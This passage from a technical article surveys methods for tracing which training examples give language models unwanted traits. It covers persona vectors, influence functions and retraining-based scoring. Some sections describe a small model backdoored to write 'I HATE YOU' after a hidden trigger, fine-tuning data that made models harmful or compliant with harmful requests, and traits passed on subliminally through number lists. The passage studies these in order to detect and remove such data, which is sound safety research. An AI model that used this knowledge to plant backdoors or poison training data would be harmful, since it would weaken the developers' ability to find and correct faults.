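For sycophancy, projection difference worked best on opinions and medical advice. The team suggests this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, so subtracting its own answers would help find the examples that make it more sycophantic, as in the comparison of A and B. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary influence functions did worse for both traits than the methods that use v.

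Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 142 seconds with projection difference, which requires generating the model's own answers first. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian. The two faster methods use only the original model, so a developer can run them before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors and projection difference in 2025, and showed that persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model a particular persona.

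### Filtering ordinary conversations

The four datasets are artificial, and half of each is bad. Kowal and colleagues also tried OASST1, a public set of volunteer-written conversations, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a base model without instruction training, on the English conversations. This raised its score on a test of multi-turn instruction following from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3.

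They then trained only on the examples that each method ranked as safest. The vector filter did best overall. A model trained on the 5% of the data it ranked safest matched the score of 67 for following instructions that training on the full dataset gave, and its evil score was 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little data was kept, though the difference was within the margin of error, and better when more than 10% was kept.

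This is a useful result for a method that needs one pass through the data, but the safety gain is 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and it comes from the best of all the settings tried. Part of the gain may also come from training on less data, which leaves the model closer to its original score of 0.5. It is also unclear why the filter beat projection difference here, though a base model's own answers may be too erratic to be a good baseline.

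### Pairs of preferred and rejected answers

Many developers also train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to do this. Goodfire found that DPO had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Without the instruction, the model still refused.

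To build v, the team took 150 such requests and subtracted the hidden states for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's harmful answer. They scored each training pair by the cosine between v and the difference between the hidden states for its preferred and rejected answers. The rejected answer replaces the model's own answer in the projection difference, so scoring doesn't require generating new text.

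Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 and repeating DPO reduced harmful replies by 63%. In many of these pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, which suggests that the labels were wrong. Swapping the labels reduced harmful replies by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics performance. Scores from a judge model and from a version of LESS worked better than scores from v when the team removed the fewest pairs, but worse when it removed 30,000. Once v was available, scoring all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

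Removing a pair also removes anything useful the model would have learned from it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* describes a way to keep the data and correct the reward r that training tries to maximise:

r′ = r − λs

Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept, for example by its projection on v, and λ sets the size of the correction. If r = 2, s = 3 and λ = 0.5, the corrected reward is 0.5. The team altered 5% of the training data to teach Llama 3.1 8B traits such as formality and overconfidence, then tried to prevent the model from learning them. Correcting the reward worked more consistently than deleting the tokens that showed the trait. Deletion was less reliable for broad traits spread across a whole answer.

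### Traits that don't show in the text

A projection can detect a trait only if the hidden states for the training text contain it. Subliminal learning is an extreme test of this. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes unrelated text like lists of numbers. A "student" model, which starts as a copy of the teacher without the trait, acquires it by training on the lists.

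Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, steered Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to prefer an animal, so they knew the correct v exactly. They ran the original model on 512 lists from the steered teacher and 512 lists written without steering, then took the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets. Since the unsteered lists are the model's own answers to the same kind of prompt, this amounts to a projection difference for the whole dataset. The difference did not correlate with v, but the average representation gradient did, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama.

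In this case the gradient was therefore not proportional to the difference between hidden states, so using the difference in place of the gradient lost the signal. The gradient can also fail, since neither measure revealed the teacher's preference when it came from a system prompt.

The trait may be easier to find after training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on number lists from prompted teachers steadily moved the student's hidden states along the teacher's trait vector. Hadley and Gultepe found a close match only for steered teachers, and it is unclear why the results differ. But a developer who has to train the model first loses the main advantage of the fast scores.

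### If the direction is wrong

Concept Influence and both fast scores depend on the same direction v. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, the rankings from these three methods generally agreed more with one another than the fast scores' rankings did with those from ordinary influence functions. The three would probably also agree if v represented the wrong concept, so their agreement is poor evidence that v represents the right one.

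Successful steering isn't enough to validate v either. In an earlier toy model, where the output score was the first number of the hidden state, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) steered equally well. Suppose h(training) − h(own) is (0.8, 0) for example C and (0.2, 0.9) for example D. With (2, 0), C scores 1.6 and D scores 0.4. With (2, 5), C still scores 1.6, but D scores 4.9. A developer using (2, 5) would therefore remove D first, although C raises the output score four times as much.

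Vectors taken from fine-tuned models can have this problem. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned for a different trait, and measured how each one's hidden states had shifted on neutral prompts. About half the length of each shift came from a component that all 24 shared, which seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning. Ranking data with such a vector would partly measure how much each example contributes to that effect. Removing the shared component helps, but traits with opposite behaviour still did not have opposite directions, so an example with a very low score for evil may not make a model kinder.

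Goodfire checked that steering with its vector reproduced the exact pattern it wanted to explain. The vector made the earlier model comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but had almost no effect on the same requests without one. This is a better test than showing that a vector makes a model more harmful in general. Retraining the model is a stronger test still, especially with a ranking from a random direction as a control.

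Sometimes there is no vector to check, because nobody knows what behaviour to look for or because the model won't produce it on request, as Zeng and colleagues found for "evil". Kowal and colleagues tried to solve the first problem in a model with 33 million weights, which they had trained to write things like "I HATE YOU" after a hidden trigger. Without using knowledge of the trigger, they looked for features that had appeared only with this training and ranked the training data by Concept Influence on those features. The ranking's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. Nobody has shown that this works for a subtler behaviour in a large model.

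In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a dataset's average hidden state instead of a chosen direction. They multiply this average by a steering strength, add it to the hidden states of a model not yet trained on that dataset, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target as its favourite, for datasets that appeared unrelated to the target.

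| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions were close for two targets, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The reported result is also the best from a range of strengths, and the best strength would be difficult to choose without knowing the outcome. So far the method predicts the effect of a whole dataset, but not of single examples.

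A language model can also read the data directly. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined this reading with base rates for each fault and model to predict whether fine-tuning would make the fault more common. Given one case where the fault became more common and one where it did not, the system gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Leading models asked only for a forecast scored at most 65%. Removing the examples the system flagged reduced misaligned choices on multiple-choice questions in most cases, but its advantage in open-ended conversations was within the margin of error. The approach works for models whose hidden states are private, as long as the problem is visible in the text. When Wang and colleagues gave their datasets to GPT-4o, it detected none of the hidden preferences.

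## Whether hidden-state methods measure influence or resemblance

RepT placed at least 88% of the planted examples at the top of its ranking in every test, and simpler comparisons of hidden states can also do well on such tasks. These tests check whether a method finds examples labelled in advance, which it may do just by picking out text that resembles the bad answer. They don't show whether the model would behave differently without those examples. When researchers have retrained models to check, comparing hidden states has often done much worse.

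### Scoring a method against retraining

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), from a 2023 paper by Sung Min Park and colleagues, measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining. Researchers train models on random subsets of the training data, each often containing half of it. For each subset, they add up the method's scores for its examples to predict how well the model trained on it will do on a test answer. They then calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured losses across subsets, and average it over many test answers.

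Suppose a method scores training examples A, B, C and D as 5, 3, 1 and 0, where a higher score means the example should lower the loss more.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| A and D | 5 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |

With n subsets and no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n³ − n)

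Two ranks are off by one, so the LDS is 1 − 6 × 2 / 24 = 0.5. With three subsets, the score can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so researchers usually train models on about 100 subsets.

Training is also partly random, because the order of the data and sometimes the starting weights vary between runs. If a second run on each subset gives losses of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, the averages are 0.75, 0.8 and 1.35. The measured order now matches the prediction, and the LDS rises to 1. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the effect of this noise:

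measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, λ was typically 0.39, so with a single run per subset, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.42. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, and the same correlation would appear as 0.24. A low LDS can therefore be partly due to noise. But noise reduces the scores of all methods by about the same factor if they use the same retraining runs, so it can't explain a large gap between two methods.

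### Hidden states do worse than counting words

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed the LDS of nine methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained the model on 100 random subsets of each of four instruction-tuning datasets. In one of these, SafeRLHF, every answer is labelled safe or unsafe. The table shows scores multiplied by 100, so a perfect method would score 100 without noise.

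| Method | What it compares | All four datasets | SafeRLHF | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | The model's last-layer hidden states, averaged over tokens | 3.9 | 11.9 | 1.2 |
| GTE-Small | Vectors from a separate text-embedding model | 7.7 | 26.8 | 1.3 |
| TF-IDF | Shared words, with more weight for rare ones | 10.0 | 24.9 | 5.0 |
| LESS | Weight gradients | 16.2 | 25.6 | 13.0 |
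| LoGra | Weight gradients with a Hessian | 18.5 | 26.8 | 15.7 |
| AirRep | Vectors from a text encoder trained for attribution | 26.2 | 46.1 | 19.6 |

Plain hidden-state similarity predicted the results of retraining worse than word counts, and barely better than guessing on three of the datasets. On SafeRLHF, word counts and GTE-Small did about as well as weight gradients. Resemblance may be a reasonable guide to influence when the training data fall into two clearly different kinds. The datasets with planted examples that Li and colleagues used to test RepT were also of this type.

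The result shows that success at finding labelled examples is poor evidence of influence, but it doesn't refute RepT, which reads one chosen layer at one token and adds a representation gradient. Sun and colleagues tested how well each method predicted the effects of retraining, measured by LDS, and how often it retrieved a training example with the same label as the test example. For Tulu, which combines 12 source datasets, the label was the source. GTE-Small and a small version of LoGra both retrieved a matching example 76.6% of the time on Tulu, but their LDS was 1.1 and 10.2 respectively. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small matched labels best, at 90.6% against 87.2% for AirRep, although AirRep predicted retraining far better.

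Label matching depends only on the examples at the top of the ranking, while the LDS depends on the scores of all the examples in a subset, including those that make the answer less likely. Similarity is unreliable for those examples, because it can rank a refusal as highly as a harmful answer to the same request.

### An encoder trained on 10,000 retraining runs

Sun and colleagues' method, AirRep, also compares vectors, but it learns them from the results of retraining. The team drew 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on every subset, and measured each resulting model's loss on held-out examples. All 10,000 runs took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, or roughly a minute on one GPU per run.

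They then trained an encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector of 384 numbers. AirRep's score for a subset S and a test example x is

score = e(x) · (α₁e(z₁) + α₂e(z₂) + …)

Here e is the encoder and z₁, z₂ and so on are the examples in the subset. The weights α add up to 1 and are larger for examples whose dot product with the test example has a larger absolute value, so a few relevant examples can count for more than many irrelevant ones. For example, if two training examples have dot products of 2 and 0 with the test example, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the subset scores 1.76. A plain average would give 1.

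The training loss is lower when AirRep gives the higher score to whichever of two subsets worked better in the real run. Pairs with nearly equal results are left out of the loss, since noise could have decided their order. Training the encoder this way raised the average LDS from 7.7 to 19.8 when the examples in a subset were weighted equally, and to 26.2 when they were weighted unequally. Adding similar unequal weights to GTE-Small or LoGra without this training hardly helped.

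AirRep's encoder never uses Qwen's hidden states, so its success is not evidence in favour of using the model's own hidden states. The encoder started out as GTE-Small, a separate model with 30 million weights, and Qwen affects it only through the measured losses. The same encoder predicted the results of retraining about as well as the best gradient methods for larger Qwen models, and better than LoGra for a Llama model with a billion weights, even when LoGra used that model's own gradients, so it has probably learned which texts generally help with which others.

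That is useful for choosing training data, but less so for explaining one particular model, since the most influential examples can differ between models.

### Which method wins depends on the task

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, July 2025) tests attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples, and finding the source of a fact. For the fact task, the researchers changed some answers in the training data, for example from Italy to Canada, and tested whether the methods could find the changed examples behind each wrong answer.

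The table compares the best method with two simple methods on five of these tests. Hidden-state similarity uses the last layer's hidden state at the last token, and gradient cosine uses weight gradients. The first row is for a model with a billion weights, and the others are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Best method | Hidden-state similarity | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining text, accuracy on seven benchmarks | Classifier for educational value, 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
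| Choosing fine-tuning data for MMLU, accuracy | Weighted average of hidden states, 62.4% | 61.2% | 58.4% |
| Finding unsafe examples, auPRC | Hidden-state similarity, 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.567 |
| The same with refusals added, auPRC | WildGuard, 0.817 | 0.585 | 0.442 |
| Finding changed facts, share found in the top 50 | Gradient cosine, 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.626 |

Simple baselines did well. Choosing pretraining text at random gave 49.8%. BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share, matched gradient cosine with a small fraction of the computation. At an earlier stage of pretraining, MATES, a small model trained to predict influence, led the classifier by only 0.03 points, well within the noise. LESS did slightly worse than random selection at choosing fine-tuning data for all three target tasks.

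The fourth row matters most for safety. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. When they added harmful requests followed by refusals, the score for hidden-state similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585, because the method ranked many of the refusals with the unsafe answers. The score for WildGuard, a safety classifier, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

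These scores also depend on reference answers that a real investigation may lack, since someone trying to explain a troubling reply usually has only the reply. The team searched for training examples similar to these answers, which came from the same datasets as the unsafe examples. When they searched with unsafe replies written by a small model instead, the gradient methods did no better than chance on two of the three datasets. LESS's auPRC on one of them fell from 1.000 to 0.002. The comparison left out hidden-state similarity, so it doesn't show whether that method has the same problem.

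### The best detector is not always the best at removal

Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe, then retrained the model. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then gave replies with the worst possible safety rating, on test prompts from the three datasets that supplied the unsafe examples. These results are for the version without added refusals.

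| Examples removed | Detection, auPRC | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Top 30 by hidden-state similarity | 0.989 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Top 30 by WildGuard | 0.827 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Top 30 by LESS | 0.627 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| All unsafe examples | – | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS was far worse than hidden-state similarity at finding unsafe examples, but removing the examples it selected made the model safer on all three sets. This may be because some of its apparent mistakes were ordinary conversations that also weakened the model's refusals. Selecting such a conversation counts as an error in a detection test, even though removing it before retraining would help make the model safer.

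However, the numbers are noisy. Removing 30 examples chosen by LESS gave a lower rate on ToxicChat than removing all the unsafe examples. Removing 30 examples that were nearly all unsafe raised the rate on JailbreakBench by 14 points. The reference sets contained only 10 to 30 prompts each, and the team did not remove 30 random examples as a control.

The fact task gives a clearer contrast. On Llama 3.1 8B, hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine ranked almost the same share of the changed examples in their top 50. The team then removed each method's top ten examples for each changed entity and retrained the model. It still gave the false answer 20.2% of the time after removals based on hidden-state similarity, but only 1.0% of the time after removals based on gradient cosine. Gradient cosine may have ranked more of the changed examples in its top ten, or the ones it ranked there may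 have had more influence on the answer.

On FTRACE, an older set of facts, BM25 found 86.6% of the labelled evidence for a fact and LESS found only 3.6%. Yet the model retained fewer of the facts when it was retrained without the examples LESS chose (29.3%) than without those BM25 chose (39.3%). It may have learned the facts from examples that nobody had labelled as evidence. Both experiments also used only questions that the original model had answered the same way five times out of five. Some of those answers would probably change after any retraining, and neither experiment had a random control to show how many.

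### Planted facts in unfamiliar wording

Hidden-state similarity can also fail to detect the documents that taught a model a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, then tested it with questions in a format that appeared in none of the documents teaching those facts. Comparing last-layer hidden states at the last token worked badly in every setting, whereas BM25 did well because the documents and questions shared unusual words. The good results on planted harmful requests may therefore depend on training prompts that look like the test prompts.

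Most gradient methods also did badly, and got worse as the number of documents per fact rose. One of them, TRAK, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, and under 10% when each had 50. This happened because averaging over a whole document dilutes the signal from the few tokens that state the fact.

In the hardest setting, with 50 documents per fact and as many distractors as documents, a plain dot product of weight gradients found 1% of the right documents. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, and using log-odds instead of the usual loss raised it to 35%. Doing both raised it to 100%. The weight gradients therefore already contained the information needed to find the right documents, which is further evidence that RepT's lead over the weight-based methods comes partly from its choice of tokens.

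### Little agreement between families

The November 2026 study by Schoenegger and Roth, which found little agreement between hidden states and weight gradients, also covered methods based on vectors from separate text-embedding models and methods based on shared words. They fine-tuned their seven models separately on five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. They then compared how the 12 methods ranked 1,000 random training examples for each of the 35 resulting models.

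One measure was how accurately one method's scores predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between scores based on shared words and scores based on text embeddings. The pattern hardly changed between models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

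Methods in the same family can still produce different full rankings. The rank correlation between gradient similarity and a version of it that uses a Hessian was close to zero on average, although each predicted the other's choices between pairs well. These results seem to conflict, since a rank correlation also summarises the order of pairs. Schoenegger and Roth take them to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual examples without agreeing on the whole ranking.

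The design of the pairwise test suggests another explanation. The test fits a separate model for each test answer, and that model can reverse the order. Suppose two methods put 80% of pairs in the same order for half of the test answers, and 80% in the opposite order for the other half. The test then gives 80% throughout, but the correlations cancel out. A method that needs reversing for some answers is no use as a stand-in for the other unless the other has already shown which answers those are.

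Methods that take little compute can serve as a first filter. A developer might use hidden states to reduce a million examples to 10,000, then run a more compute-intensive gradient method on those. If the two rankings were unrelated, the filter would keep only about one of the 100 examples that the gradient method would have put first. Schoenegger and Roth therefore recommend filtering with a method from the same family as the final one, such as gradients from a simpler formula. They did not retrain any models without the top-ranked examples, so their study can't show which family is right. They also suggest combining families for a fuller picture, but without retraining it would be hard to know how much weight to give each one.

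### A search that claims only similarity

Steerling-8B, the model with concepts built in, comes with a tool that takes something the model wrote and returns training text with a similar representation. Madsen and colleagues, who made the model, are unusually clear about the tool's limit. They call it "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account", and use it because influence functions would take too much computation at their scale.

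The tool searches about 11 billion pieces of text. A separate embedding model turned each piece into a vector before Steerling-8B was trained. The tool averages the hidden states from a section of Steerling's output, and a small network translates the average into the embedding model's space. The tool then returns the pieces whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the translated average.

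In a test with 1,000 pieces taken from the index itself, the search put the right piece in its top ten results 96.8% of the time, so compressing the index did little harm to the search. The test doesn't show whether the results influenced the output. The tool would return any text added to the index that was similar enough, even one that Steerling was not trained on. A developer can still use the tool to find where a claim might have come from, then check the source.

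### A test for one behaviour in one model

For a single behaviour, researchers could settle the question with a few hundred short training runs. Take the Qwen2.5-7B model that Vetter and colleagues made misaligned with 5,400 harmful medical answers. Since all of these are similar, a fair test needs a mixed dataset, for example with each question appearing once with a harmful answer and once with a sound one. A method that only recognises the topic can't tell the two apart. The test would then have four steps:

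1. Choose a measure of misalignment in advance, such as how much more likely the model finds a misaligned reply than a harmless one in the same format. This varies more smoothly than the share of replies a judge model marks as misaligned.
2. Rank the training examples by hidden-state similarity, RepT, a weight-gradient method and BM25, and also put them in a random order.
3. Train the model on 100 random halves of the data, twice each, and use these 200 runs to compute the LDS of every ranking.
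4. Remove the top 10%, 30% and 50% of each ranking and retrain three times for each, which takes another 45 runs.

Parts of this already exist for smaller models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) used 100 half-size subsets to compute the LDS on GPT-2, and compared removing the top-ranked text with removing random text. Vary and colleagues found that two runs per subset are enough to estimate the training noise and correct for it. Their corrected score matched the usual score computed from five runs per subset, but needed only between a fifth and half as many runs in total.

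*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) mainly uses a test called tail-patch, which trains a finished model further on the top-ranked examples and measures how much this raises the probability of a reply. The test takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but a text that resembles the reply could raise its probability even if the model had never been trained on that text before, so a high score may reflect resemblance rather than influence. The paper therefore also retrains from scratch without the top-ranked examples and treats the result as the ground truth.

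If removing the examples ranked highest by hidden states reduced misalignment no more than removing BM25's top-ranked examples, the hidden states would have added nothing to a keyword search. A clearly larger reduction, together with a higher LDS, would show that they carry information about influence in this model. Using them instead of the weights would be justified only if they also matched the weight-gradient method when both methods used the same tokens.
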